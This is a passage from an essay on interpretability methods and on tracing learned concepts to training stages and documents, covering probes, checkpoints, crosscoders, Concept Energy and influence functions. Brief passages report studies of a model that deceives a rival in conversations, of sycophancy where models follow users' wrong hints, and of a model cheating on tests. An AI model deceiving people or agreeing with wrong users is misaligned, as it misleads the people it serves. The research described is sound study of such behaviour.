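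One algorithm suggests that the network first learned "or" and later added an exception, while the other suggests that it learned two special cases and combined them. The evidence from the finished network fits both algorithms, so it doesn't favour either history. Even if further tests ruled out one algorithm, the other could still have more than one possible history, as in the example of y = wx.

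Further experiments can sometimes remove the first kind of ambiguity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network that copies its input to two places, A and B, and outputs "A or B". Either copy is enough to produce the right output, so a researcher might think A is the whole mechanism. Switching off A rules this out, because B still produces the right output.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation lets people predict and control a network. That is reasonable for someone who wants to stop a model from cheating on tests, but less helpful for finding out why it learned to cheat, because two explanations that are equally good for control may point to different causes in training. The network in the experiment was tiny. Nobody can list every circuit in a large language model, so we don't know how many rival explanations it would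 allow.

### Descriptions from a second model

Researchers increasingly use language models to describe a network's internal activity. This saves labour, but the descriptions also reflect the describing model's own knowledge. In Heap and colleagues' study, the description of the "trainers" pattern mentioned people who train others, but the passages that activated it most were also about shoes and simulators.

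Li and colleagues invented the biographies to test Patchscopes and LIT, two methods for inserting activity from one model into another and asking the second model questions about it. They first repeated an earlier test with questions such as which currency a country uses. When Llama was the describing model, LIT answered 64 per cent correctly on average and Patchscopes 38 per cent. But Llama also got 64 per cent when the researchers gave it only the original text, so the test could not show that the methods extracted anything from the activity beyond what was in the text.

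The biographies allowed a stricter test because only the fine-tuned model had learned them. In one version, people's names fitted their attributes, as when a name is typical of a country, and LIT identified the country 72 per cent of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people and fine-tuned a new model on them, LIT's score fell to 3 per cent. Its answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the new model had learned. In a version where the names and attributes were both made up, the two methods scored zero on all six attributes.

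The researchers then reversed the arrangement, fine-tuning the describing model on made-up people and giving it activity from a model that had never encountered them. That activity should have held no information about these people, but the describing model still gave correct answers 12 to 50 per cent of the time. Some of these may have been lucky guesses from a short list of options, but even those guesses would have relied on the describing model's own training, because the other model had never trained on the list.

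These results matter for the argument from resemblance. Suppose a model describes some activity in Claude as representing the shame of someone caught in a lie. The description sounds human partly because the describing model learned from human writing, and it might have sounded human whatever the activity was. This criticism applies to any claim of human origin that rests on how naturally a model can describe a pattern. It doesn't apply to the Jacobian lens, which uses no second model, or to Anthropic's comparison of emotion vectors with human ratings. A fair test would check whether descriptions of activity from a random network sound just as human.

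### Asking the model itself

One could also ask Claude where its concept of desperation came from. It might well say that it learned the concept from human writing, and it might be right, but its answer would be weak evidence even if it were honest.

A model computes its answer from its weights and the prompt. If the prompt contains nothing about the training history, the answer cannot carry more information about that history than the weights do. In information theory this is the data processing inequality,

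I(history; answer) ≤ I(history; weights),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. For y = wx, the weight reveals nothing about which of the two pairs produced it, so no report computed from the weight could reveal it either.

A large model's weights contain traces of its training, but the model may be unable to read them. Gradient descent changes the weights without recording which document caused each change. The model has also trained on many documents about how language models work, including claims that they learn their concepts from people, and it can repeat these claims whether or not they are true of the concept in question. Post-training also shapes how a model talks about itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes a similar problem, that models' explanations of their answers often do not match the computation that produced those answers, because many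 plausible explanations fit the same behaviour.

Some models can report that researchers have injected a thought, or describe a habit they acquired through fine-tuning. These reports concern the model's present activity or behaviour. A model could describe its own fear vector perfectly without having any information about whether the vector came from novels or newspapers.

Researchers could test whether a model's account of where its concepts came from deserves any weight. They could fine-tune copies of one model so that each learns the same new concept from a different kind of document, with no document saying what kind it is, and then ask each copy where the concept came from. If the copies trained on stories named news reports as often as stories, their answers would be guesses.

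## What checkpoints from training add

Different training histories can produce the same concept, and the finished network may not show which one occurred. Checkpoints, the copies of a network that developers save during training, preserve part of this history. A researcher with a series of checkpoints can see roughly when a concept appeared and whether the network used it straight away.

In The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), Naomi Saphra, who studies how networks change during training, argued for using checkpoints. Saphra said that people who examine only the finished network are prone to just-so stories, or plausible but untested explanations. Saphra's example was the cuckoo. For centuries, Europeans believed that a bird feeding a cuckoo chick was honouring a guest, but once people considered how the cuckoo's behaviour had evolved, it seemed more likely that the bird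 had been tricked.

A network may also contain structures whose current form reveals little about why they developed. Some may be left over from early training, like the human tailbone, and others may be side effects that never did anything useful. One structure may also have to exist before another can form.

In Saphra's example, language models represent two words similarly when the words are close in a sentence's grammatical structure. These models may have learned grammar, or only that words such as "football" and "match" often occur together. Evidence from earlier in training favours the grammar explanation. Networks first learn relations between nearby words, then learn longer-range relations more easily when they can build them from familiar short phrases.

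Saphra also wrote that "causal claims require interventions", so watching a network develop is not always enough. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), including Saphra, set a higher standard in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*. They want researchers to predict a network's properties before training ends, correct training that is going wrong, and eventually design training that reliably produces the desired properties.

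### Following one concept

Researchers can follow a concept through training by running a probe on every checkpoint. They can apply the same probe throughout or retrain it each time, but both methods can give misleading results.

Suppose a network's activity has two dimensions, and "plural" lies along (1, 0) at one checkpoint and (0, 1) at a later one. A probe trained at the first checkpoint uses only the first number, so at the later checkpoint it can't detect "plural" even though the network still represents it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports drift this large in real networks. Probes fell to near-chance accuracy within 1,500 further training steps, and correcting for rotation recovered only about half of the drift.

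A retrained probe can find the concept in its new direction, but it may also learn something else. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows this in a single model that was not trained further between probes. The researchers trained each probe to detect truth in the model's exchanges with an ally, then tested it on exchanges with a rival, whom the model often deceived. They retrained the probe for each version of the prompt, and its score on the rival exchanges ranged from 0.08 to 1, where 0.5 is chance and 0 means the probe ranks everything backwards.

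For the prompt with the largest gap, the retrained probe and an unchanged one were both perfect with the ally, but with the rival the retrained probe scored 0.08 and the unchanged one scored 0.986. The unchanged probe's score shows that the model's activity still contained information about what was true. The retrained probe had learned something that matched the truth only with the ally, perhaps what the model was about to say. If its score had fallen like this between two checkpoints, a researcher might have reported that the concept had disappeared.

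An internal concept must also affect behaviour, so researchers need to repeat steering at each checkpoint, but this has its own pitfalls. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave Pythia models a list that paired items with tasks, followed by distracting text, and asked which task belonged to one of the items. When the 1.4-billion-weight model answered wrongly, they steered it towards either the answer a probe read from its activity or the correct answer.

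| Training step | Errors repaired, steering towards the probe's answer | Errors repaired, steering towards the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 of 324 | 9 of 324 |
| 8,000 | 56 of 298 | 239 of 298 |
| 143,000 | 174 of 271 | 241 of 271 |

By step 8,000, the model already responded to most pushes towards the correct answer. Pushes towards the targets chosen by the probe became more successful later, but much of that gain may have come from the probe choosing better targets rather than from the model becoming more responsive. In the model with 6.9 billion weights, both kinds of steering improved substantially after step 8,000, so the same explanation may not apply there.

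### One dictionary for all the checkpoints

Training a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint would avoid having to choose a concept in advance, but pattern 5 in one dictionary would have no connection to pattern 5 in the next. A crosscoder solves this by learning a single dictionary for all the checkpoints. It takes the activity that the same token produces at each checkpoint, h₁, h₂ and so on, and condenses it into one sparse list z. A separate decoder Dₜ for each checkpoint then reconstructs that checkpoint's activity from z. In a simple version, training minimises

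Σₜ ‖hₜ − Dₜ(z)‖² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ zᵢ‖dₜᵢ‖,

where dₜᵢ is the direction that represents pattern i at checkpoint t, and ‖dₜᵢ‖ is its length. The second term penalises length, so a pattern that does not yet exist at some checkpoint gets a length near zero there. If the pattern for plural nouns has length 0 at step 500, 0.4 at step 2,000 and 1 at the end, it began to form between steps 500 and 2,000. This works even if its direction has turned in the meantime.

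Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied crosscoders to a middle layer of two Pythia models, one with 160 million weights and one with 6.9 billion. They used 32 of the 154 public checkpoints, 20 of them from before step 10,000. To check whether the length of a pattern's direction measures the pattern's strength, they trained probes to detect each pattern at each checkpoint. Probes made fewer errors when the direction was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87 between length and error.

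Most patterns developed in one of two ways. Some existed in the random starting weights, weakened and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Others began to form around step 1,000, after the model had read about 2 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of its training text. So the apparently meaningful patterns that researchers find in random networks seem mostly to fade, and many later concepts did not develop from them.

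Around step 1,000, most directions also turned nearly perpendicular to their earlier orientations, then turned more gradually. A probe trained on the finished model would therefore probably miss a concept that was already present in a checkpoint from before step 1,000.

Before this turning point, the models mainly learned how often each token occurs and which tokens tend to follow which. Their prediction penalty came close to the lowest possible using these statistics alone. Ge and colleagues call this period the statistical learning phase and the period after it the feature learning phase.

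Simpler patterns tended to form earlier in the second phase. In the larger model, patterns that respond to the preceding token appeared at around steps 1,000 to 5,000, while those that recognise a repeated sequence mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated 100 patterns for complexity, the ratings had a correlation of only 0.31 with when each pattern peaked, which leaves about 90 per cent of the variation in timing unexplained.

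The patterns also affected behaviour. In the smaller model, removing a few dozen of them disrupted tasks such as choosing "are" after "The teachers near the desk".

The cause of the turning point is less clear. Both models were trained on the same text in the same order, so they may have changed at the same step because of the text at that point, the amount of text before it, or their developer's training schedule. Retraining one of them on the same text in a different order could rule out the text at that point as the cause.

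Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used crosscoders to compare checkpoints of three models with about a billion weights each. They estimated how much each pattern helped the model make verbs agree with their subjects. One pattern in Pythia detected plural nouns for people, such as "students". Of its total effect across three checkpoints, 2 per cent was at the checkpoint after 1 billion tokens of training, 68 per cent at 4 billion and 30 per cent at 286 billion.

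Pythia's accuracy on these tasks had passed 90 per cent by 4 billion tokens of training and then stayed level. New patterns still became important after that, including one for nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions". A network can therefore reorganise its concepts without a visible change in performance. Bayazit and colleagues caution that the choice of checkpoints can affect such findings.

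### Concept Energy

Crosscoders show when a pattern grew, but not whether the concept mattered to next-token prediction at the time. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) introduced Concept Energy to measure this in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. They first train a linear probe for a concept at one layer of one checkpoint. The directions the probe uses make up the concept subspace.

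They then find the directions in which a small change to the network's activity would most affect the penalty for the next token. For each token in a sample, they calculate the gradient g, a vector that records how quickly the penalty changes with each number in the activity. Averaging the products ggᵀ over all the tokens gives a matrix G, the average gradient outer product. The share of the squared gradient inside the concept subspace is

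π = tr(UᵀGU) / tr(G),

where the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal.

Suppose the activity has two dimensions and two tokens give the gradients (3, 1) and (3, −1). G then has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the concept lies along the first axis, its share is 9/10. A random direction would have an average share of 1/2, so the concept's score is log₂(0.9 / 0.5), or about 0.85. Each additional point means the share is twice as large relative to chance.

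Finally, the researchers calculate the same score for a probe trained on random labels, the control used earlier to detect memorised words, and subtract it from the original probe's score. If the control probe read the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, its share would be 1/2 and its score 0, so the Concept Energy would be 0.85.

Wang and colleagues applied this to Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion weights, at 19 checkpoints from step 1 to step 143,000. Their 12 concepts included the frequency of a token, its part of speech, and whether it names a person or place. For each concept, they compared the time of the first clear peak in Concept Energy with the time when decodability rose most steeply. Decodability is how much better a probe did on the real labels than on random ones. They treated the two events as simultaneous if they were less than half a checkpoint interval apart.

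The energy peak came first for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. On this evidence, a model's predictions usually become sensitive to a concept's directions before the concept becomes much easier to read. However, nearly half of the energy curves for individual layers had more than one peak, and using the first one favours an earlier date. The researchers also tried dating the change by the highest peak and by the step at which half of the total positive energy had accumulated.

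| How the energy event is dated | Pythia-410M: before / same time / after | Pythia-1B: before / same time / after |
|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11 / 1 / 0 | 9 / 2 / 1 |
| Highest peak | 8 / 2 / 2 | 7 / 3 / 2 |
| Half of total energy | 4 / 5 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 3 |

Under the last definition, energy has almost no lead. The results therefore support the claim that sensitivity begins early, but not the claim that most of it appears before the concept is easy to read.

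Behaviour can change later still. For subject–verb agreement in the smaller model, decodability rose fastest at about step 300 and energy first peaked at about step 360, which the researchers count as simultaneous. The model's accuracy on agreement didn't rise fastest until about step 1,400, so dating the concept by accuracy would have placed it more than 1,000 steps too late.

Concept Energy cannot show which training text produced a concept, because the researchers calculated the gradients on a sample of Wikipedia text, not on the documents the model was training on at each step. The measure also ignores the sign of a gradient, since g and −g give the same product ggᵀ. A high value therefore means that prediction is sensitive to the concept's directions, but it doesn't show whether training is strengthening or weakening the concept.

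### Memorisers that seem to abstract

Researchers also use the order in which abilities appear to infer how a network learns. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, followed GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, as it learned verbs that take recipients, such as "give" and "sell", and verbs that take destinations, such as "go" and "walk". At each checkpoint they recorded the model's predictions for the noun after phrases such as "goes to the", to see whether it learned to distinguish the two classes before or after it learned what was peculiar to each verb.

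In GPT-2, the verb classes separated about 50 training steps before verbs within a class began to differ. Jian and Manning found the reverse order in a simple model that only counted which words occurred with each verb. They concluded that GPT-2 has a bias towards learning abstractions.

*Exemplars in Disguise* (Houghton and Kapatsinski, August 2026) showed that a learner with no abstractions can produce the same order. The simulations used two classes of verbs, and learners estimated each verb's distribution only from observations of that verb, so data about "give" could not affect the estimate for "sell". One learner's estimates moved smoothly from equal probabilities for all words to each verb's true distribution. In 85 per cent of runs, this learner seemed to learn the classes first.

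A second learner counted words and estimated the probability of word w after a verb as

(count of w + k) / (n + kV),

where n is the number of observations of that verb, V is the size of the vocabulary, and k controls how cautious the learner is. When k is 0.01, seeing a word once makes it 101 times as probable as a word the learner has not seen. When k is 1, it makes it only twice as probable. This caution determined which kind of knowledge seemed to come first:

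| k | Classes first | Individual verbs first | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 98% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 41% | 17% |
| 1.0 | 70% | 17% | 10% |

In the remaining runs, the simulation did not detect both events. With a small k, a few chance observations quickly make the verbs look different from one another. A large k suppresses this effect, and the result then depends on how each event is detected. The test for classes requires only that distances between classes be consistently larger than distances within them, so tiny differences can pass it. The test for individual verbs requires the average distance within a class to exceed a fixed threshold, which takes longer.

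Houghton and Kapatsinski acknowledge that GPT-2 may still learn abstractions first. Jian and Manning also had other evidence, such as the probabilities of individual nouns moving together across verbs of the same class. But the order of the two events is weak evidence for abstraction, because pure memorisation can produce the same order.

The same problem could affect other inferences from learning curves. Researchers also detect Concept Energy's first peak and the steepest rise of a probe's score in different ways, so part of the gap between them could come from how the two events are defined. Before treating the order of two events as evidence of a mechanism, researchers should check that learners without the mechanism produce a different order under the same tests.

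### What a date can rule out

Checkpoints provide the most reliable evidence about which stage of training produced a concept. If a concept is already present and affects behaviour at the end of pretraining, post-training did not create it. For example, *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to agree with users who are wrong, by adding hints such as "I think the answer is B" to multiple-choice questions. In most of the models tested, a few attention heads accounted for much of the tendency to follow these hints. Those heads were already present in the pretrained models, although many people blame post-training for sycophancy.

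When the researchers copied the pretrained query and output weights for these heads into a post-trained model, it followed wrong hints about as often as before, so post-training had not built the tendency into those weights. But post-training did affect when the model followed hints. After fine-tuning on only about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a hint, a pretrained Llama model followed hints in chat format as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples.

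A concept's apparent absence from an early checkpoint is much weaker evidence than its presence, because the checkpoint may fail a test only because of the test's format. In chat format, four of the six pretrained models rarely answered questions correctly even without a hint, so there were few correct answers for a hint to change. This made post-training seem to increase hint-following in four models. When the researchers compared the pretrained and post-trained versions in plain text, which both could read, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of the four.

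The answer also depends on which property is claimed to have arisen. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) followed 29 models through post-training and compared how they responded to opposing opinions on individual items. The pretrained versions' patterns of response across items had a median similarity to the released models' patterns of only 0.03, on a scale where the released model scores 1. Post-training therefore largely determined which items a model gave way on, even if the heads that allow it to follow a hint were already there.

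Knowing when a pattern formed can also narrow the search within pretraining. Suppose a pattern in Pythia is absent at step 1,000 and established by step 4,000. Text used only after step 4,000 cannot have caused the pattern to form, although it may have helped to maintain or change it. Attribution methods can then focus on the text used between those steps, which is about 6 billion tokens, or 2 per cent of the training text.

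The cause may not lie entirely within those steps, however, because the model may have needed earlier text to learn something the concept depends on. And if the developer shuffled the corpus, those 6 billion tokens contain roughly the same mixture of novels, news and reference works as any other 6 billion, so the timing alone isn't evidence for novels over news. The pattern may have formed then only because the model had read enough text or had learned the simpler patterns it needed.

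To identify the cause, researchers have to change the training, as Macar and colleagues did when they repeated OLMo 3.1's preference training with altered data.

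## Tracing a concept to particular training documents

A large corpus has too many documents to retrain a network without each one in turn. The training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3, contain about 3.2 billion documents. Influence functions use a single trained network to estimate how it would differ if a document had been left out of training. Statisticians devised them in the 1970s to measure how much a single observation affects an estimate, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied them to machine learning.

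### The calculation with four numbers

Suppose the training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the model is a single number m that should lie close to all of them. Training minimises the average penalty

J(m) = ¼ Σ ½(xᵢ − m)².

The slope of J is m − 4, so the best value of m is 4, the mean. Now reduce the weight of the 10 by a small amount ε. This subtracts ε · ½(10 − m)² from the penalty, and the slope becomes

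(m − 4) + ε(10 − m).

At m = 4 the second term is 6ε, so m has to fall by about 6ε to bring the slope back to zero. Each number has a weight of ¼, so removing the 10 completely means setting ε to ¼. The formula then predicts that m will fall by 1.5, to 2.5. The true answer is 2, the mean of 1, 2 and 3.

The formula underestimates the change because it assumes that m keeps moving at its initial rate. As the 10 loses weight, the total weight of the data falls, so each further reduction moves m more. The error shrinks quickly as the data grow. The formula captures 75 per cent of the true change with four numbers and 99.9 per cent with 1,000.

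For a network with N training examples, the estimated effect of removing example z on some quantity f is

change in f ≈ (1/N) ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here ∇L(z) is the direction in which removing z would push the weights. The matrix H measures how strongly the training data as a whole resist movement in each direction, and multiplying by its inverse turns the push into a movement. ∇f measures how much f changes as the weights move. In the example, f is m itself and H is 1, so the formula gives ¼ × (4 − 10), or −1.5.

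### What the formula estimates in a deep network

The formula may be less accurate for language models than for the example with four numbers, even though a single document is a tiny part of a corpus. That example has one best answer, which training reaches. A deep network has many settings of the weights that fit the data about equally well, and developers usually stop training before it settles on any of them.

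Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, compared influence estimates with retraining and traced most of the disagreement to three causes. The first is that the formula starts from the finished weights, whereas retraining starts from random weights and may end at a different solution. The second is that H often has no usable inverse, so researchers add a constant to it, which penalises any movement away from the finished weights. The third is that retraining an unfinished network changes it partly by training it for longer, whether or not an example is removed. The straight-line error and the numerical error in inverting H were at least ten times smaller for most of the networks they studied.

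Bae and colleagues found that influence functions instead closely estimate what they call the proximal Bregman response function. This function describes the result of adjusting the finished network to predict one document less well while keeping its weights and its other predictions close to what they were. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, similarly interprets its influence scores as responses to giving a sentence more weight, not as direct predictions of retraining without it.

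The claim that a concept would not have formed without a document is about a network never trained on that document, but the influence formula describes a small change to a network that was. Suppose a network first learned to track fear from children's stories and was later trained on a great deal of news that used the same concept. By the end of training, the news might be the main thing keeping the pattern in place. An influence score calculated from the finished network could then be higher for the news than for the stories, even if the concept would never have formed without the stories.

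Koh and Liang's early results fit this account. Their estimates closely matched the results of retraining for a simple handwritten-digit classifier with a single best solution. For a small neural network, they retrained from the finished weights instead of from scratch, which is closer to what the formula estimates.

H is also difficult to compute because it has one entry for every pair of weights, or about 200 trillion entries for a network with only 14 million weights. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, made the calculation feasible for large models by approximating H, and took the adjustment described by Bae and colleagues as their target. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, reported that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tried.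 They attributed this to the approximations, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had finished, and the fact that changing a model's weights need not change its behaviour.

### From outputs to concepts

Researchers usually choose f to be the penalty on some output, such as "Paris" after a question about France. But f can be any quantity that varies smoothly with the weights. If a concept lies along the direction v, f can be v · h, the strength of the concept in the network's activity h. The same formula then ranks training examples by their estimated effect on the concept's strength.

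In an early attempt, *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) trained image networks on a tenth of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained probes for two concepts, snakes and boundaries between finely detailed and smooth areas. They used a related attribution method called TRAK to rank the training images by their importance to the probes' answers. The top images for snakes looked sensible, showing whole snakes for probes on deeper layers and snake-like textures for those on an earlier layer.

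The researchers then removed up to 10,000 of the top-ranked images, about 8 per cent of the total, and retrained the networks. The new probes were as accurate as the old ones. Konz and colleagues concluded that the networks learn these concepts from a broad range of images rather than a few special ones.

This reading is reasonable, but probes are a weak test of it. The researchers trained the new probes on the same labelled pictures as before, including those of snakes, and a probe can pick out snakes using features the network learned from other animals. For the second concept, they measured accuracy on only 20 images.

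### The induction-head experiment

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) applied influence functions to the internal parts of language models and checked the results by retraining. They mainly studied induction heads, which are attention heads that continue patterns from earlier in the text. If a text has mentioned "Harriet Vane" and the word "Harriet" appears again, the head finds what followed "Harriet" last time and makes "Vane" more likely. It does the same with meaningless strings, so after A B … A it makes B more likely.

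An induction head copies patterns and doesn't track any particular idea, so it isn't an internal concept like fear. It is a convenient test case because researchers know what it does and can measure it precisely. Chen and colleagues also studied previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one and can supply information to induction heads.

They scored each training sequence z by

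I(z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f,

where the gradients and H cover only the weights of the head in question. The minus sign appears because this version estimates the effect of giving z more weight, not of removing it. For induction heads, f measures how much the head itself raises the score of the correct next token in random sequences that repeat. For previous-token heads, f is the share of attention that goes to the preceding token.

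The experiment used the four smallest Pythia models, which have 14 million to 160 million weights. Chen and colleagues trained them from scratch with the original settings and saved frequent checkpoints during the period when the heads form. They then scored every training sequence from that period. For the induction head of the smallest model, they scored 1,024,000 sequences, from steps 1,000 to 1,999.

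They then repeated the training. In some runs, they blocked the network from learning from the top-ranked sequences, which made up at most 10 per cent of the total, and the heads formed later or more weakly than usual. In other runs, they inserted extra copies of these sequences, and the heads formed sooner. Blocking or duplicating the same number of randomly chosen sequences had little effect.

This is much stronger evidence than a list of plausible documents, because retraining confirmed a prediction, based on the ranking, about the effect of changing the training data. The random runs also rule out the possibility that removing any similar amount of data would have slowed the heads' development.

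Many of the top-ranked sequences were highly repetitive. They included XML files, mathematical formulas in LaTeX, rows from databases and nonsense such as "AczgAczgAczg". Such text gives the network plenty of practice at continuing patterns, though none of it describes how to do so. But repetition did not fully explain their effect. The researchers assembled a comparison set with the same repeated groups of two and three tokens, matched for subject area and predictability. Adding this set helped the heads less than adding the top-ranked sequences did.

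Chen and colleagues also had another language model describe the patterns in the top-ranked sequences and write programs that generated new text with the same patterns. Adding the generated text raised the induction score by 10 to 16 per cent across the four models. So the structure of the text seems to matter more than its content.

### Whether the sequences were necessary

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the top-ranked sequences affected when the induction heads formed much more than whether they formed. The models eventually reached similar scores whether the researchers had blocked the sequences, duplicated them or left them alone. The heads also continued to strengthen when the network could not learn from a random 95 per cent of the sequences in the period. Chen and colleagues describe the top-ranked sequences as necessary for the heads to develop, which is a stronger claim than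 these results support, but they also call the heads' eventual formation a "collective property" of the training data.

Neither result shows that induction heads would form without repetitive text. For the smallest model, even 5 per cent of the sequences would be about 51,000 sequences of 2,048 tokens each, and many would contain repetition. The network had also learned from all the text before that period. To find out whether repetition is necessary, researchers would have to remove it from the whole corpus, which would be hard without destroying ordinary language.

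Some heads may also compensate for changes in others. In the model with 160 million weights, changing the data weakened some heads and strengthened others, so a sequence that matters to one head may matter less to the network's overall ability to copy. The formula does not account for this because it estimates only the direct effect on the chosen head's weights, not effects through other parts of the network.

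### Causes that can replace one another

Documents can be necessary together even when none of them is necessary alone. In an invented example, a network forms a concept once it has read any 1,000 suitable documents. Its corpus contains 5,000 of them, spread evenly over 100,000 training steps. The table shows what happens when researchers change the number of suitable documents but keep them evenly spread. It assumes that an extra copy counts as another document.

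| Suitable documents in the corpus | Step at which the concept forms |
|---|---|
| 5,500 (500 duplicated) | about 18,200 |
| 5,000 (original corpus) | 20,000 |
| 4,500 (any 500 removed) | about 22,200 |
| 999 (any 4,001 removed) | never |

The network forms the concept slightly later if any 10 per cent of the documents are removed and earlier if 10 per cent are duplicated, but it has the concept by the end of training in both cases. The concept still depends on the documents, because a network trained on none of them would never form it. A researcher who tried only these two changes might wrongly conclude otherwise.

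The induction heads followed the same pattern of delay, acceleration and similar final scores. The results are therefore compatible with complete dependence on repetitive text, though they don't prove that the heads formed for the same reason. The same is true of the image networks, because Konz and colleagues removed about 8 per cent of their images and enough useful ones may have remained.

A better approximation would not solve this problem. Even if researchers could retrain the network 5,000 times, leaving out a different document each time, they would correctly find that removing any one document made no difference to the finished network. The individual effects would add up to zero, even though the documents together produced the whole concept. Shapley values would give each document 1/5,000 of the credit, but again only because of the rule for dividing it.

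Milder forms of the problem are common. If the earlier data contained a second 10, the mean would be 5.2. Removing one 10 would lower it by 1.2, but removing both would lower it by 3.2, more than twice as much. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) noted in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* that removing a fixed share of the training data is a large change, and that influence estimates for such changes can be far from the true effect.

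*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem. The usual method adds up the estimates for individual examples, so it ignores whether two examples duplicate or complement each other. The paper adds a term for each pair of examples that accounts for how much their effects overlap. In six tests on fairly small models, the new estimates tracked the results of retraining substantially better than the old ones. But the correction still relies on how the network responds to small changes near its finished state. In the example with 5,000 documents, small changes have no effect on whether the finished network has the concept, so the correction would be zero too.

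### Searching for matching text

Other tools look for training text that resembles what a model writes, without estimating whether that text caused the output. The best known is OLMoTrace, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built for the OLMo models. It searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of a model's training data for exact matches to parts of an answer, and takes about 4.5 seconds on average.

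The search is fast because the developers sort every position in the corpus in advance by the text that follows it, like entries in a dictionary. Each step of a lookup can then discard half of the remaining positions, so searching 4.6 trillion positions takes about 42 steps. For each point in the model's answer, the tool finds the longest stretch of text starting there that appears word for word in the corpus. It keeps the stretches that are long or contain rare words, and shows up to ten documents for each.

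When an OLMo model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, the tool matched "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The match shows that the phrase was in the training data, but not that the model needed that document to write it, because the phrase is ordinary English and the training data included much other fantasy. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat matching documents as causes of the output, although they chose this kind of search partly because they expect overlapping text to be influential.

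The lack of a match doesn't show that an output is independent of the training data. In *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) had a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights write about four technical subjects. They collected six-token runs in which the model gave every token a probability of at least 90 per cent. Despite these high probabilities, about 59 per cent of the runs did not appear anywhere in the training corpus. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because the search tool tokenized text differently from the model and could have missed some matches.

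Text matching is well suited to description claims, because a single match can disprove the claim that no document in the corpus discusses a subject in certain words. It is less useful for a concept that can be expressed in many different ways, such as the desperation of a character who searches a recycling bin at night.

### Comparing predictions with the whole corpus

*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, July 2026) compares a model's predictions with statistics from its entire training corpus. If a phrase occurs 1,000 times in the corpus and the next word is "of" 600 of those times, the corpus gives "of" a probability of 0.6. A model that could represent any pattern of predictions would minimise its training penalty by matching these probabilities exactly.

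Izzo tested Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights on phrases of different lengths and frequencies. The models' next-word predictions matched the corpus almost perfectly for 20 per cent of the phrases. The predictions differed most from the corpus when a phrase had occurred only once or twice, because the models had not simply memorised what came next. Even for common phrases, the models were often inaccurate when many different words could follow.

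This method can predict a model's output without identifying a document that caused it. If researchers removed a random half of the 1,000 occurrences, "of" would still follow about 300 of the remaining 500, so its probability would still be about 0.6. A prediction may also match the corpus for another reason, such as a general rule the model learned from other phrases. The method concerns predictions for text that occurs in the corpus, so it doesn't directly address internal concepts.

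Developers can also train a model to name its sources. *DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave each of five training datasets a label and taught two models with 8 billion weights to add the right label to their answers when asked. On new questions, the models chose the correct dataset about 96 per cent of the time. However, a separate model with about 1 billion weights, trained to recognise which dataset a response resembled, did slightly better. The label can therefore be correct because an answer resembles the data in one dataset, and the model might have given the same answer without training on that dataset.

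### How far the evidence reaches for larger models

According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), researchers have largely developed attribution methods separately from ways of evaluating them, because exact answers require retraining. Most tests that involve retraining use small networks or little data.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) carried out one of the most careful of these tests in *Under the Influence*. They chose a property of the training text, such as a fact or the grammatical form in "The boy hurt himself", and trained one model on text that included it and another on text that did not. They looked for cases that only the first model got right, which is good evidence that it had learned from the sentences missing from the second model's training text. They then checked whether influence functions picked out those sentences. The models resembled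 GPT-2 and were trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens.

On average, the sentences with high influence scores were relevant, but some did not contain the property. The results varied with the property, the size of the model and the method of approximating H. Sindlinger and colleagues chose properties that belong to particular sentences. A concept such as desperation may be harder to trace, because a network could learn it from many passages that each provide a little evidence.

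In earlier work on models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, Ruis and colleagues found that the 500 most influential documents included ones supporting the fact in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases. Chang and colleagues found that an ordinary keyword search was better than an influence method at finding passages that stated a fact. The influence rankings could still be right, because a model may have learned a fact from text that only implies it. Without retraining, we can't tell whether that happened or the method failed.

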